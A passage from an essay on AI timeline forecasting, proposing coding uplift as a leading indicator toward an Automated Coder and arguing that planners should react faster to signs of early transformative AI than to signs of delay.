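Tracking research progress also requires a measure that changes before the thresholds in the table are reached. The AI Futures Project suggests coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Its simplest model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months,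 and gives May 2028. On that path uplift would reach 5 in June 2027, so reaching it several months earlier would be a reason to shorten the plan. Uplift has to be measured the same way each time, because a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in April.

Planners should respond faster to signs that transformative AI will arrive early than to signs that it will arrive late. A team that prepares for 2028 and finds it has until 2035 can usually change direction, but a team that relaxes too soon may not be able to make up the lost time. Planners should therefore change very little after a single month of slow progress, but respond to a refused inspection immediately, even if that means working through the weekend.

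Some news should change the plan even if it doesn't change the median date. Suppose a new learning algorithm ended the data shortage in the same year that the United States and China agreed to a slowdown. A forecaster's median might still be 2035. But new chip factories would now add to the danger if the agreement failed, and a researcher halfway through a five-year project would have time to finish it only if the agreement's inspections kept working.
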